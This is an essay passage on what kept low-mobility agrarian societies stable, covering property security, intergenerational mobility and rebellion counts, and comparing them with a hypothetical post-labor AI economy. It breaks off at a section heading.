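# What kept low-mobility agrarian societies stable, and what that suggests for post-labor orders

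## Agrarian societies with secure property and little advancement

A low-mobility agrarian society is a farming society with a state, in which most people die in the rank they were born into. Medieval England, France before 1789, Tokugawa Japan, Qing China and Russia under serfdom all fit this description to some degree. In most of them, landholders could expect to keep their land and leave it to their children, few people from lower ranks ever joined them, and the order of ranks lasted for centuries. This combination is puzzling because secure property mainly benefits those who already have some. The large majority, who always owned little and expected to rise little, would seem to have had little reason to respect the arrangement.

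Rank is a person's standing in a publicly recognized hierarchy. An estate here means a rank with its own legal rights and duties, such as the nobility or the clergy. A serf is a farmer born unfree whom the law ties to a lord or manor and who owes that lord labor or dues. Customary tenure means holding land under established local rules rather than the general law of the state. Social mobility is movement between ranks, but economists also use the term for how loosely children's standing is tied to their parents'. Much of the disagreement over how closed these societies were comes from using the term in these two different senses.

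### Gellner's model of the agro-literate polity

In *Culture in Agrarian Society*, the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner (1983) outlined how such societies were organized. He called them agro-literate polities, meaning farming societies with a state and writing, in which only some people can read. The state concentrates force in a few hands. Writing, which seems to have begun with accountants and tax collectors, lets a class of literate specialists concentrate law, doctrine and records. Gellner called this class the clerisy, and its members were often rivals of the soldiers. In some places their office passed from father to son, while in others the clerisy was closer to an open guild.

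The ruling class in this model is a small minority, rigidly separate from the peasants and itself divided into layers of warriors, priests, administrators and townsmen. Each layer cultivates its own style of life, because clear marks of difference reduce friction over rank. Gellner's example is Tunisia in the early nineteenth century, where the ruling stratum considered itself Turkish although its members could not speak Turkish, had very mixed ancestry and took in recruits from below. The peasants live in inward-looking villages. Economic need keeps them in one place, and their dialects and customs drift apart. Rulers want taxes and peace from them and have no interest in helping villages communicate with each other.

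Gellner built the model to explain why nationalism was absent before industry. It bears only in passing on why the order lasted, chiefly through his suggestion that fixed divisions made inequality seem natural. The model also implies, though he did not dwell on it, that peasants who share a dialect with only a few neighboring villages are poorly placed to act together against a ruling class that communicates across the whole territory. The anthropologist Alan Macfarlane (1996), in *Review of Ernest Gellner, Conditions of Liberty*, admired Gellner's work but complained that many of its assertions lack documentation, that it largely ignores eastern Asia and that its stages of history are too tidy. The complaint about Asia matters here because two of the five cases are Asian, and Qing China in particular had fewer legal barriers between ranks than one would expect from the model.

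### Five societies

In medieval England, the security of property depended on the kind of tenure. The historian Bruce Campbell, in *Factor markets in England before the Black Death*, traces freeholders' security to the legal reforms of Henry II in the 1160s and 1170s, which separated landholding from personal obligation to a lord and gave freeholders rights they could defend in the royal courts, even against a lord. Serfs, whom English lawyers called villeins, had no such rights. They inherited their status, were subject only to their lord's court, and held their land at his will under the custom of the manor. By the early fourteenth century they made up just under half of all tenants, and villein tenure covered just over half of all tenanted land. Custom still gave villeins some protection. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in his draft chapter *Institutions*, stresses that by 1300 many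 tenants held at fixed rents with hereditary right, and that villein land changed hands between unrelated families in an active market.

Old-regime France divided its subjects into clergy, nobility and a third estate that included everyone else, from bankers to day laborers. Many peasants held their plots under customary tenures, which they could sell or bequeath as long as they paid dues to the local lord, or seigneur. Their hold on the land was fairly secure, but their income was less so because royal taxes fell mainly on commoners. The crown's creditors were also at risk, since the crown defaulted on part of its debts more than once, as in 1770. Clark notes that successful merchants and government officers kept replenishing the nobility. They often did so by buying offices that carried noble status.

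Tokugawa Japan (1603–1868) divided ranks more sharply. Samurai warriors lived mostly in castle towns, while villages managed their own land and were jointly responsible for the rice tax. Farm households held registered plots and passed them down. The shogunate banned the permanent sale of farmland in 1643, but people still transferred land by pawning it. In some ways lords had the least secure holdings, because a shogun could move them to another domain or take their domain away. Clark thinks most preindustrial elites were fairly open, but he makes an exception for the samurai, who seem to have been a closed group.

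Legal bondage had nearly vanished in Qing China (1644–1912). Kenneth Pomeranz's *Land Markets in Late Imperial and Republican China* reports that most bondservants were free by the early Qing, and that the law no longer punished a tenant who struck his landlord more harshly than a landlord who struck his tenant. Private households held the vast majority of the land, officials very rarely confiscated any, and many tenants in the south and east had land rights they could sell. Property was less secure where families held land in common. Junior kinsmen sometimes leased out a lineage's hillsides without authority, and magistrates usually let the lessees stay until the lease ended.

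Serf Russia is a contrasting case. The law code of 1649 allowed lords to recover runaway peasants without any time limit. In 1785 Catherine II confirmed the nobles' property rights, which covered their serfs, and promised that no noble would lose his estate without a trial. A lord could sell serfs, sometimes apart from the land. The law did little to protect a serf's own goods from his lord, though village custom usually let each household use an allotment of land. Russia therefore secured the property of a few and gave most people very little security until Alexander II freed the landlords' serfs in 1861. If the order of ranks lasted there too, stability does not require ordinary people's property to be secure.

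### How secure the property was

The best numerical evidence on property comes from England. For the *Institutions* chapter, Clark used land sales from the records of religious houses and private families to compute the average price of farmland relative to farm produce for each decade from 1200 to 1349. This relative price hardly changed, even though king and barons were in armed conflict in 1215–19, 1233, 1258–65 and much of 1312–26. Clark compares this with a district near Ghent in Flanders, where land fell to less than a fifth of its 1550s value by the 1580s as armies fought over the region. He concludes that high politics in England left local property rights undisturbed.

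Steady land prices are good evidence that the risk of losing land changed little, but weaker evidence that the risk was low. If a field yields a rent R each year, and buyers want a yearly return r on a safe asset and see a yearly chance d of losing the field, they will pay roughly P = R/(r + d). With r at 5 percent and no risk, the price is twenty years' rent. A constant risk of 5 percent halves the price to ten years' rent but leaves it just as steady. A buyer would then earn a rent of 10 percent on the price, and English returns were in fact high. Using rent charges and the returns on holding land, Clark (1998) found in *The Cost of Capital and Medieval Agricultural Technique* that capital earned at least two and a half times as much before 1350 as after 1750. Campbell, using Clark's figures, puts interest on private loans in the thirteenth century at 9 to 12 percent. He points to other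 possible causes, such as the Church's ban on usury and clumsy procedures for recovering debts, and the price series does not show whether high returns came from these or from a constant fear of loss. The series also rests on the archives of abbeys and landed families, so it probably covers freehold far better than the land of villeins.

Taxes, like prices, suggest that property was secure. English government spending before the sixteenth century was typically below 1.5 percent of national income, and Clark estimates that all taxes before 1689, including the Church's tithe, took less than about 6 percent. His figures for Ming and Qing China range from 4 to 8 percent, and those for the Ottoman central government are lower still. He argues that rulers could tax lightly because they already owned the land, and in England land rents came to about 20 percent of all income. Secure property therefore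 largely meant secure incomes for a rich upper class, the people with whom the king governed.

The Chinese evidence consists of contracts and lawsuits instead of price series. By the late Ming, printed forms for sales, rentals and mortgages had spread across the country. In theory, a land transfer was void unless the parties registered it and obtained an official stamp, but Pomeranz reports that magistrates routinely upheld unstamped contracts and often sent disputes back to the middleman who had witnessed the deal. Paying the land tax gave farmers such a strong claim to land that some on newly cleared land bribed officials to put them on the tax roll. From the sixteenth century, a single field could have two owners. One owned the subsoil and collected rent, and the other owned the topsoil and had the right to farm it. Each could sell or mortgage his share separately. A seller could also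 make a "live" sale, which let him buy the land back even years later.

In the published abstract, Pomeranz concludes that these markets were quite efficient, although the government played a smaller part in settling disputes than in early modern western Europe. The Chinese case shows that custom and contract can secure property with only light support from courts. Security also reached well below the elite, because a tenant with topsoil rights owned something his landlord could not easily take. But Pomeranz found no sign that magistrates struck down contracts for being one-sided, or because one party could not read them.

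### How much people moved

Researchers usually measure persistence between generations with a regression of the form y = a + bx + e, where x is the parent's status, y is the child's, and e is everything else that affects the child's status. A parent's advantage vanishes in one generation if b is 0 and passes on in full if b is 1. For modern incomes and schooling, b mostly falls between 0.2 and 0.6.

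Few medieval records link fathers to sons, so Clark turned to surnames. Clark and Cummins (2013), in *Surnames and Social Mobility*, collected the surnames of people who attended Oxford and Cambridge from 1170 to 2012 and compared each surname's share of students with its share of the population. For example, they took rare surnames that had appeared at the two universities in 1800–29. In the next generation, 1830–59, these surnames made up 11.86 percent of students with English surnames and 1.18 percent of the population, so they were overrepresented by about ten to one. Assuming that status follows a bell curve of the same width in this group and in the population, Clark and Cummins calculated that the group's average status must have been 1.05 standard deviations above the national average. A generation later the overrepresentation had dropped to about seven to one, which implies an average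 of 0.76 standard deviations. The correlation between the two generations is then 0.76 divided by 1.05, or 0.72. A constant correlation of 0.73 fits the whole period from 1830 to 2012.

For earlier centuries, Clark and Cummins followed three groups of high-status names. Surnames taken from places, such as Atherton, give a correlation of 0.83. The names of landholders whose estates royal officials investigated between 1236 and 1299 give 0.90, and those of Norman landowners in the Domesday Book, the survey of 1086, give 0.93. Clark and Cummins prefer the lowest figure because rising families may have adopted the grander names, which would have kept the average status of those names high. They settle on 0.83 before 1800 and 0.73 since. *Surnames and social mobility in England, 1170–2012*, the published version of the study, gives a range of 0.70 to 0.90. The medieval estimates are rougher than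 the modern ones because student lists are incomplete and the names' shares of the population before 1538 are projected backward from later marriage records.

Small differences in b add up over generations. At 0.4, an advantage shrinks to a tenth of its size in two and a half generations, or about 75 years. At 0.73 this takes about 220 years, and at 0.83 about 370. But Clark (2022) emphasizes that every elite and every low-status surname group in England eventually drifted to the average.

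Clark had earlier described more mobility. In the draft chapter he calls medieval England highly fluid and cites the accidents of inheritance. In wills from around 1620, a third of male testators outside London left no surviving son and 11 percent left four or more, so land and position were constantly passing sideways or being split up. On the royal manor of Havering in 1251, four tenants held more than 200 acres each while 41 held less than one. These facts are compatible with a correlation of 0.83 if much of the movement is luck that cancels out across relatives, so that individuals rise and fall a good deal while their lineages barely shift. Clark and Cummins suppose that each family has an underlying status with a variance of 1, and that historians observe this status plus a random part with variance s². If the correlation between parent and child in underlying status is b, the observed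 correlation is b/(1 + s²), which is 0.4 when b is 0.8 and s² is 1.

The sociologists Torche and Corvalan (2016) reject that reading in *Estimating Intergenerational Mobility With Grouped Data*. They show that overall persistence is a weighted average of persistence within groups and persistence between group averages, each weighted by its share of the total variance. Clark measures only the part between groups. A surname average can reflect inherited ability, as Clark suggests, but it can equally reflect region, ethnicity or how others treat the group, and researchers cannot distinguish these causes from the averages alone. The result also depends on which names the researcher picks. Clark chooses names because they are at the very top or bottom, which favors groups that differ for lasting reasons.

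A recent test supports them in part. *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* (Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler, 2026) compared methods on the same American men, observed in the 1940 census and linked to their fathers in 1920. When occupations were scored, linking sons directly to fathers gave an estimate of 0.39. Replacing the father's score with the average for his surname in the full census gave 0.59. Using surname averages from a separate 5 percent sample, which mostly left out the men's own fathers, gave 0.29. *Name-Based Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* (Santavirta and Stuhler, 2024) had already identified this sensitivity to sampling. Del Pizzo and colleagues argue that surnames give extra weight to the traits passed on most reliably, such as race and place of residence in the American data. A trait that persists at a rate of one fifth is nearly gone after three generations,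 while one that persists at four fifths takes about twenty to fade as far. Surname estimates are therefore a poor guide to a son's chances given his father's position, but a reasonable guide to how slowly differences between lineages fade. This slower measure is arguably more relevant to how an order of ranks lasts for centuries, but it does not prove Clark's further claim that institutions make almost no difference.

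China offers direct evidence on officials. Clark cites the historian Ho Ping-ti's finding that between 1371 and 1904 commoners usually made up 40 percent or more of those who entered the highest levels of the bureaucracy by examination. Later historians, among them Robert Hymes and Benjamin Elman, disputed Ho's conclusions, and Hymes drew attention to marriage networks among elite families. The figure also shows where successful men came from, not what chance an ordinary man had of succeeding. If, for illustration, established families were 2 percent of the population and took 60 percent of the places, a son of such a family would have had more than seventy times the chance of a commoner's son, even though commoners took 40 percent of the places.

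*Social mobility in the Tang Dynasty as the Imperial Examination rose* (Wen, Wang and Hout, 2024) uses 3,640 tomb epitaphs of elite men who died between 618 and 907. The correlation between a father's office rank and his son's was 0.41, close to estimates for American men today. Before 690, men from prominent aristocratic branches held offices about two steps higher on a 19-step scale than other men whose fathers had the same rank. After 690 that advantage disappeared and success in the state examinations mattered more, though the father's rank mattered throughout. Everyone in the data had a family able to commission an epitaph, so the study measures mobility within the elite and not how often a farmer's son entered it. Including the rest of the population might well raise the correlation.

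These studies are consistent with the idea that agrarian societies had low mobility, but for a different reason than the one usually given. By Clark's numbers, the link between generations in preindustrial England was only somewhat stronger than it is now. The main difference was that agrarian societies had few elite positions. If 2 percent of positions are elite and a perfectly fair lottery refills them every generation, 98 percent of peasants' children still remain where they began. Legal barriers such as serfdom and closed warrior status further limited mobility, as did an economy that grew too slowly to create many new positions.

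### The comparison with a post-labor order

A post-labor order is a society in which most human work has little or no market value. It could come about through an AI-run economy, in which AI systems and machines do nearly all production and administration. People who owned property in such a society might keep it securely, but everyone else would have lost the most common modern way of acquiring it, which is working for it. Their position looks like that of peasants under a landed elite, but with a large difference, because the elites of all five agrarian societies lived on the work of the people beneath them and so had to keep those people alive, in place and at work. The question is which of the forces that held the older orders together depended on that need, and which could operate without it.

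## Why a post-labor economy might fix people's positions

Few peasants rose in agrarian societies because there were few higher positions to rise to, but some people did rise through trade, office, war and the Church. In a December 2024 essay, L Rudolf L argued that AI could permanently close the modern equivalents of these routes.

### L Rudolf L's argument

He starts from the premise that AI turns capital (factories, data centers, software and the money that pays for them) into a general substitute for labor. Once AI systems do almost every paid task better or more cheaply than people, owners no longer have to hire anyone to get something done.

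In a post-labor economy, money should buy results far more reliably than it does now. Rich people often fail to hire talented people because they cannot judge talent, it is scarce, and very able people tend to care about things other than pay. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, yet it fell far behind SpaceX. An AI system that works at the level of a star engineer would remove these obstacles, since anyone with enough computers could run as many copies as they liked.

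People who start without money would lose their best ways of getting ahead. Investors could fund hundreds of AI-run start-ups instead of looking for human founders. Human scientists would no longer make the important discoveries, and a thinker with a new worldview would have to compete with a flood of AI-written ones. L Rudolf L expects politics to be the route least affected, since most people probably want a human in office.

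His last premise is that no great leveling of wealth will follow. Governments may well pay everyone a basic income, so that nobody starves. But they will also be racing each other to build AI, which takes vast amounts of capital, and he doubts they will prioritize redistribution while they are courting the owners of that capital.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes L Rudolf L's best case, in which society resembles a richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone lives well, but people can pursue their ambitions only in local social and political games. In a worse case, those who held capital when AI replaced labor become a permanent aristocracy, which he supposes the rest would mostly accept. In the worst case, states and firms keep shifting resources from people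 to AI until humanity dies out. The first two futures offer about equally little chance to rise, but they differ in how much power the owners have over everyone else. If only the premise about leveling fails, nobody rises by working, but governments could still even out fortunes in each generation.

### Capital with and without workers

A year later, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel worked out the economics in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, because of how capital and labor combine.

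Two inputs are gross complements if an input's share of total income shrinks as it becomes more plentiful, because its price falls faster than its quantity grows. They are gross substitutes if the share grows instead. A common textbook formula for output is Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where K is capital, L is labor and a is a weight between 0 and 1. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, capital's share of income is aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]. With a = 0.3 and K = L = 1, that share is 30 percent. If capital then grows tenfold while labor stays the same, capital's share falls to 4 percent when ρ is −1 (complements) and rises to 58 percent when ρ is 0.5 (substitutes).

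As long as capital needs workers, inequality that comes from accumulation alone corrects itself, because rich people who accumulate capital push down their own returns and push up wages. Trammell and Patel give the example of a third hammer, which adds little to a worker with two hands. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports this view of the American economy, and they point out that capital's share of income tends to be smaller in countries with more capital per worker. Piketty's contrary evidence comes mainly from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, where heavy regulation of capital and wartime destruction could explain the pattern just as well. Machines that need no workers remove the correction. Another robot is then useful however many there already are, and the owners' share of income rises toward 100 percent.

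An obvious objection is that people will keep paying for human nurses, teachers, priests and musicians. Trammell and Patel accept that if human work remains a bottleneck for some important services, demand for it could soar and labor's share of income could even increase. But their argument requires only that buyers don't shift most of their spending to human-made services as machines make everything else cheap, because they find the machine-made versions close enough. Some jobs could then survive, and wages could be high in absolute terms, while still making up a trivial part of all income. The objection remains open because the outcome depends on the tastes of people with very high incomes, which nobody has yet been able to observe. It matters for mobility because a poor singer can get rich in a world that pays well for human singers.

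The United States in late 2026 is far from either outcome, although labor's share of income is at a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at a preliminary 53.0 percent of nonfarm business output for the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. On a broader measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

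AI cannot have caused most of this decline, because labor's share of income started to fall in 2001. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr pointed this out in a November speech. Barr attributed part of the drop to changes in how statisticians assign income to labor or capital. For the rest, he listed labor-saving technology, industries with fewer competitors and workers' weaker bargaining power. However, the fall has been particularly steep over the past year.

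Firms are taking up AI quickly but report few effects on jobs. In the Census Bureau's regular business survey, 3.7 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023. The bureau has since widened the question to cover any business function, and by October 2026, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees said yes (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Yet when the bureau asked last winter how AI had affected total employment over six months, 95.7 percent of firms reported no change, and the rest split about evenly between gains and losses (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found a similar result for the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three. Both surveys predate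 the models of the second half of 2026, so they are a weak guide to AI's later effects.

### How unequal incomes could become

Most of the forecasts use the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally a group divides something such as income. It equals the average income gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income. It is 0 if everyone has the same income and approaches 1 if one person in a large population has all of it.

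Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. They expect it to rise further because rich and poor people hold different assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, typically a modest house, which is of little use in a robot factory. Company shares stand to gain much more, and fewer people own them. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of public stock, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, the next 40 percent own 6 percent and the bottom half own 1 percent. The Gini coefficient for stock ownership would be 0.90 even if each group divided its shares equally, so the true value is probably higher.

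This estimate is sensitive to its inputs. According to EconoTimes, the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey of household finances found that households between the middle and the top tenth own 17 percent of public stock, not 6 percent. With that figure, and the top 1 percent's share still at 54 percent, the same calculation gives about 0.85. Trammell and Patel's figure of 0.95 for incomes after full automation is even less certain, because they offer it as an example of where inequality might settle and do not calculate it. The highest Gini coefficient for income on record in any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

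No agrarian society could have reached 0.95, for a reason that Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, made precise. Suppose that everyone must receive at least a subsistence income s, since people who get less for long will die. Let average income be α times s, and let an elite that makes up a share ε of the population take everything above subsistence. The Gini coefficient is then

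G* = (1 − ε)(α − 1)/α,

which approaches (α − 1)/α as the elite becomes very small. In their example, 100 people have a total income of 1,050 units and subsistence is 10. Ninety-nine of them get 10 each, the one remaining person gets 60, and the coefficient is only 0.047. If total income grows to 2,000, the one rich person can take 1,010 and the coefficient jumps to 0.495. The highest possible value is thus about 0.5 when average income is twice subsistence, and 0.99 when it is a hundred times subsistence. Milanovic and colleagues call this rising limit the inequality possibility frontier.

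They then compared the limit with estimates for 28 preindustrial societies, from the Roman Empire in the year 14 to British India in 1947. Most of the estimates come from social tables, which list the classes of a society with their numbers and average incomes. Average income ranged from about 1.5 to 6.8 times subsistence. The extraction ratio, meaning actual inequality as a share of the possible maximum, averaged 76.8 percent, with a median of 75.5 percent. In England it fell from about 69 percent in 1290 to 55 percent in 1759. A typical country around 2000 had a ratio of just under 40 percent. But the Gini coefficients of the old societies averaged 0.46, not much above those of the countries that now occupy the same territory.

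Some of these numbers are rough. The table for China in 1880 has only three classes, which may be why China comes out as the most equal of the 28. Mughal India has a ratio of 113 percent, which no society could sustain. Milanovic and colleagues suggest that the data are wrong or that some people really were starving. Still, on average, agrarian elites took most of what they could, and poverty kept the total low.

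An AI-run economy would lift that limit. If average income were a hundred times subsistence, a Gini coefficient of 0.95 would mean an extraction ratio of 96 percent, well above the agrarian average. Even then, if everyone outside a tiny elite had the same income, that income would be five times subsistence, more than the average person had in most of the 28 societies. The weak point is the guarantee of subsistence, because owners in a post-labor order, unlike landlords, would lose no output if other people went hungry. The minimum would therefore depend on politics or goodwill, and without a minimum the maximum possible coefficient rises to 1.

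### Whether the ranking would freeze

People can still change places in a very unequal society. Trammell and Patel name four conditions under which inequality would merely settle at a high level after full automation: everyone pays the same tax rate, suffers no shocks to wealth, saves the same fraction and earns the same return. Every fortune would then grow at the same pace, so the ranking of families by wealth would never change. The measure used for agrarian mobility, which relates children's wealth to their parents', would be close to 1 if families were the same size.

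Families do save at different rates, which can widen or narrow the gaps in wealth between them. Suppose capital returns 20 percent a year. A family that reinvests nine tenths of its return grows its wealth by 18 percent a year, and one that reinvests half grows its wealth by 10 percent. If the first family started with a hundredth of the second's wealth, it would catch up in about 66 years. Alexander imagines much faster growth, with a basic income of $50,000 and early returns of a thousandfold a year, so that anyone who invested half the payment would have $25 million by the start of the second year. His example suggests that the largest gap might be between generations, because people born later would have missed the best years for investing.

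Trammell and Patel are less hopeful that people could rise by saving, because the rich tend to save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Investing has fixed costs, and some of the fastest-growing firms sell shares only to large investors. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19 percent in 2025. Today the founders and early employees of such firms receive some of the gains, so new fortunes keep displacing old ones. That source of turnover ends once machines that somebody owns replace human entrepreneurs. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and without wages they would have nothing to invest unless someone gave them money.

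Another reply to L Rudolf L is that cheap labor of every kind will make something else scarce, such as chips, electricity or rare minerals, and whoever controls it will gain at the expense of today's rich. Such turmoil among owners is plausible, but L Rudolf L answers that chip factories and power stations are capital too. Nobody would acquire them by working. Raw materials account for only about 5 percent of world income, though Trammell and Patel expect that share to rise in the very long run. New families could displace old ones at the top, as merchants and officials did in the French nobility, without giving people at the bottom a better chance to rise.

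AI also evens out some advantages before it removes the need for labor. A person who cannot afford a law firm can now get competent legal drafting for very little money. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI cut the time college-educated professionals needed for writing tasks by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent, with the largest gains for those who had done worst without it. Such gains narrow the gaps between workers and could help some of them acquire capital during the transition, but they do not help people whose work no one will pay for anymore.

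Inheritance could break up large fortunes, as it often did in agrarian England. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild gets a sixteenth. Alexander raises this point but does not expect it to matter much, since some of the rich will have few heirs. Trammell and Patel add that owners can restrict what their descendants do with the wealth. Trusts already let families prevent heirs from spending an inheritance quickly, and AI trustees might enforce such terms more strictly than people do. Landed families used entails, which stopped an heir from selling the estate, until most Western countries abolished them one to two centuries ago.

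This argument assumes that shares issued before the transition will still be honored after it. Alexander thinks AI might upset the world so thoroughly that ordinary property loses its meaning. Even without that much upheaval, if convincing forgeries became common, owners would depend heavily on whoever keeps the registers to prove what they own. English land kept its value through the civil wars of the thirteenth century because courts and local custom went on working, and similar institutions might protect titles through this transition too. If they failed, people who directly controlled AI systems could displace passive shareholders, but that one-time change would hardly make it easier for everyone else to move up.

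### Whether anything would level wealth

A government could limit all of these effects by taxing capital. Alexander thinks this is fairly likely, because voters may tolerate large fortunes while growth depends on entrepreneurs but be less generous to "immortal unemployed plutocrats". Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should become easier in one respect, as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. They recommend high, progressive taxes on capital, especially on large inheritances.

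Trammell and Patel's main worry is that capital will leave countries that tax it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax on capital, so he puts all his new investment in the other. At a return of 5 percent, the low-tax country would have twice as much of his capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. At 100 percent, this would take a year at most. Robot factories also would not need skilled workers nearby, so they could go almost anywhere. A country that attracted enough of these factories might outgrow all the others and become too strong for other countries to punish. Trammell and Patel therefore think that a lasting capital tax would have to be global, and they call their own hope of achieving one tenuous.

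L Rudolf L's pessimism about redistribution rests on historical evidence, mostly from the historian Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* (2017). Scheidel argued that large reductions in inequality have nearly always followed one of four catastrophes: mass-mobilization war, violent revolution, state collapse, or a deadly pandemic. The Black Death, for example, killed so many people in the fourteenth century that the survivors could demand higher wages and lower rents.

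Critics have questioned whether catastrophe is either sufficient or necessary to reduce inequality. The economic historian Guido Alfani found that the plague of 1630 killed a large part of northern Italy's population without reducing inequality much, so catastrophe alone is not enough. He argues that rich families had by then learned to protect their estates from division. Catastrophe may not be necessary either, since income inequality fell in most of Latin America in the 2000s without any disaster, although Scheidel doubted that this decline would last. The economist Daniel Waldenström, in his 2024 book *Richer and More Equal*, attributes most of the West's twentieth-century leveling of wealth to ordinary households buying homes and building up pensions, and gives less weight to war and confiscation.

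The dispute matters less for a post-labor order because several of the mechanisms on both sides depended on labor. Plague raised wages by making workers scarce, and mass war made governments depend on millions of soldiers and factory hands. Waldenström's peaceful route also depended on wages, which most households used to pay for their homes and pensions. Revolution, state collapse or a tax could still destroy fortunes without a labor market. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might use part of the tax proceeds to give every newborn some capital, which would replace the savings that households can no longer make from wages.

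## What counts as stability, and how much unrest there was

Revolution and state collapse are two of Scheidel's four levelers, and agrarian history has many examples of both. Many of these upheavals replaced the people at the top and left the ranks below them much as before. When historians call an agrarian society stable, they may mean that people seldom protested, that rulers kept their thrones for a long time, that a dynasty or state lasted for centuries, or that the order of ranks survived. A society can have any one of these without the others, and the puzzle about low mobility concerns only whether the order of ranks survived.

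### How the four meanings come apart

The Roman state lasted for centuries even though its emperors often died violently. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 emperors died by murder, by suicide or in battle, yet the empire survived until 476 in the west and 1453 in the east.

In China, the social order mostly outlived the dynasties. Zhu Yuanzhang, who founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, was a poor peasant's orphan, but his government revived the examinations for office and continued to tax villages through registers of land and households. When the Manchus replaced the Ming in 1644, after rebels had taken Beijing, they put their own hereditary military caste at the top and held examinations again within two years. The ranks of landlord, tenant and scholar-official survived, although war had ruined many of the families in them. But the great aristocratic clans of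 the Tang did not survive as a class, and bondage had mostly disappeared by the early Qing, so the claim that China kept its social order is better supported over five centuries than over twenty.

Tokugawa Japan had thousands of protests, but a single regime ruled it for more than two and a half centuries. A dynasty can also survive a change in social ranks, as in Russia, where the Romanovs ruled for more than fifty years after serfdom ended.

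### Counting rebellions in France

The largest count for any one country comes from the historian Jean Nicolas, who collected records of French rebellions with 63 collaborators from 1983 to 1999. *The Jean Nicolas Database* (Gay 2025) contains all the records, which describe 8,516 events between 1661 and 1789. Nicolas wanted to refute the view that popular revolt had largely died out by the mid-seventeenth century, and he defined rebellion broadly. An event had to involve violence and at least four people from more than one family, and express a group's need to survive or assert itself. He chose four because the authorities banned larger gatherings when they feared disorder.

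Under this definition, a rebellion did not have to challenge anyone in power. Nicolas counted student riots, fights between neighboring parishes, festivals that got out of hand, and strikes, even peaceful ones. Almost a quarter of the events involved salt smuggling, often a gang fighting off the guards who enforced the salt tax. Where the records give a number of participants, the median is 21, and more than half of the events with a known duration ended within two hours.

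The total depends heavily on how many people an event must involve to be counted. *Introducing HiSCoD* (Chambru and Maneuvrier-Hervieu 2024) merges Nicolas's list with many others into a database of more than 20,000 conflicts from about 1000 to 1870. One of its sources, a list of English food riots, leaves out events with fewer than about 50 participants, while another accepts groups of three. Nicolas judged that 24 percent of the rebellions he listed had more than 50 people, so applying the English minimum would cut the French total to about 2,000. About 92 percent of the events in HiSCoD took place in France and England, mainly because historians there had already made lists. Chambru and Maneuvrier-Hervieu therefore warn against using the raw totals to compare countries or periods, though some differences are real. Food riots, for example, were common in eighteenth-century France and England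 but rare in Spain before 1766.

HiSCoD also includes a French count from after the legal estates were abolished. The historian Aurélien Lignereux found 3,791 episodes of resistance to the gendarmerie, the rural police, between 1800 and 1859. That is 63 a year, compared with 66 a year in Nicolas's survey, even though Lignereux counted only clashes with the gendarmerie. The definitions differ too much for a real comparison, but these figures give no evidence that abolishing the estates made the countryside calmer.

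### What the archives miss

Two neighboring districts in Brittany show how much a count of rebellions can depend on how thoroughly the records were searched. Nicolas's survey lists 418 rebellions for Loire-Atlantique and only 100 for Ille-et-Vilaine, which had more people. A master's student had worked systematically through Loire-Atlantique's court records, but nobody had done the same for Ille-et-Vilaine until 2022, when the historian Brice Évain found 87 more rebellions there, nearly doubling the district's total. Northeastern France looks peaceful in the survey partly because only two of the 14 historians Nicolas asked for help there agreed. Gay suspects that rebellions rose from the 1740s partly because officials recorded or repressed more of them.

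Even a complete reading of the records would find only the unrest that someone wrote down. A crowd that got what it wanted before any official arrived may have left no record, and most villagers who hid grain or worked slowly on the lord's land left none. Some courts also kept much better records than others. Those of the Court of Aids in Paris, which heard tax cases, account for a third of the tax rebellions that Gay could trace to archives.

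### The Japanese counts

Japanese historians call collective protests ikki, which include petitions backed by force, riots and the wrecking of houses. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Protests, Rebellion, Mass Hysteria*, a set of lecture slides, lists 3,212 protests against feudal authorities, 3,200 disputes inside villages and 488 urban disturbances, but gives no source. Barrington Moore's *Japanese Peasant Protests and Revolts in Comparative Historical Perspective* (1988) cites then-recent Japanese research that found about 3,000 violent outbreaks against authority between 1590 and 1871, which is close to the slides' first figure. James White's *Cycles and Repertoires of Popular Contention in Early Modern Japan* (1993) analyzes 7,664 incidents between 1590 and 1877. This total is more than twice Moore's because White also counts conflicts among commoners. It is closer to the sum of the slides' three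 categories, which is 6,900.

The protests were unevenly spread over time. Moore describes a lull in open rebellion from about 1640 to 1720, although riots, forceful appeals and flight from oppressive lords continued. Outbreaks became much more frequent after about 1765 and peaked in the 1860s.

### How often a village rebelled

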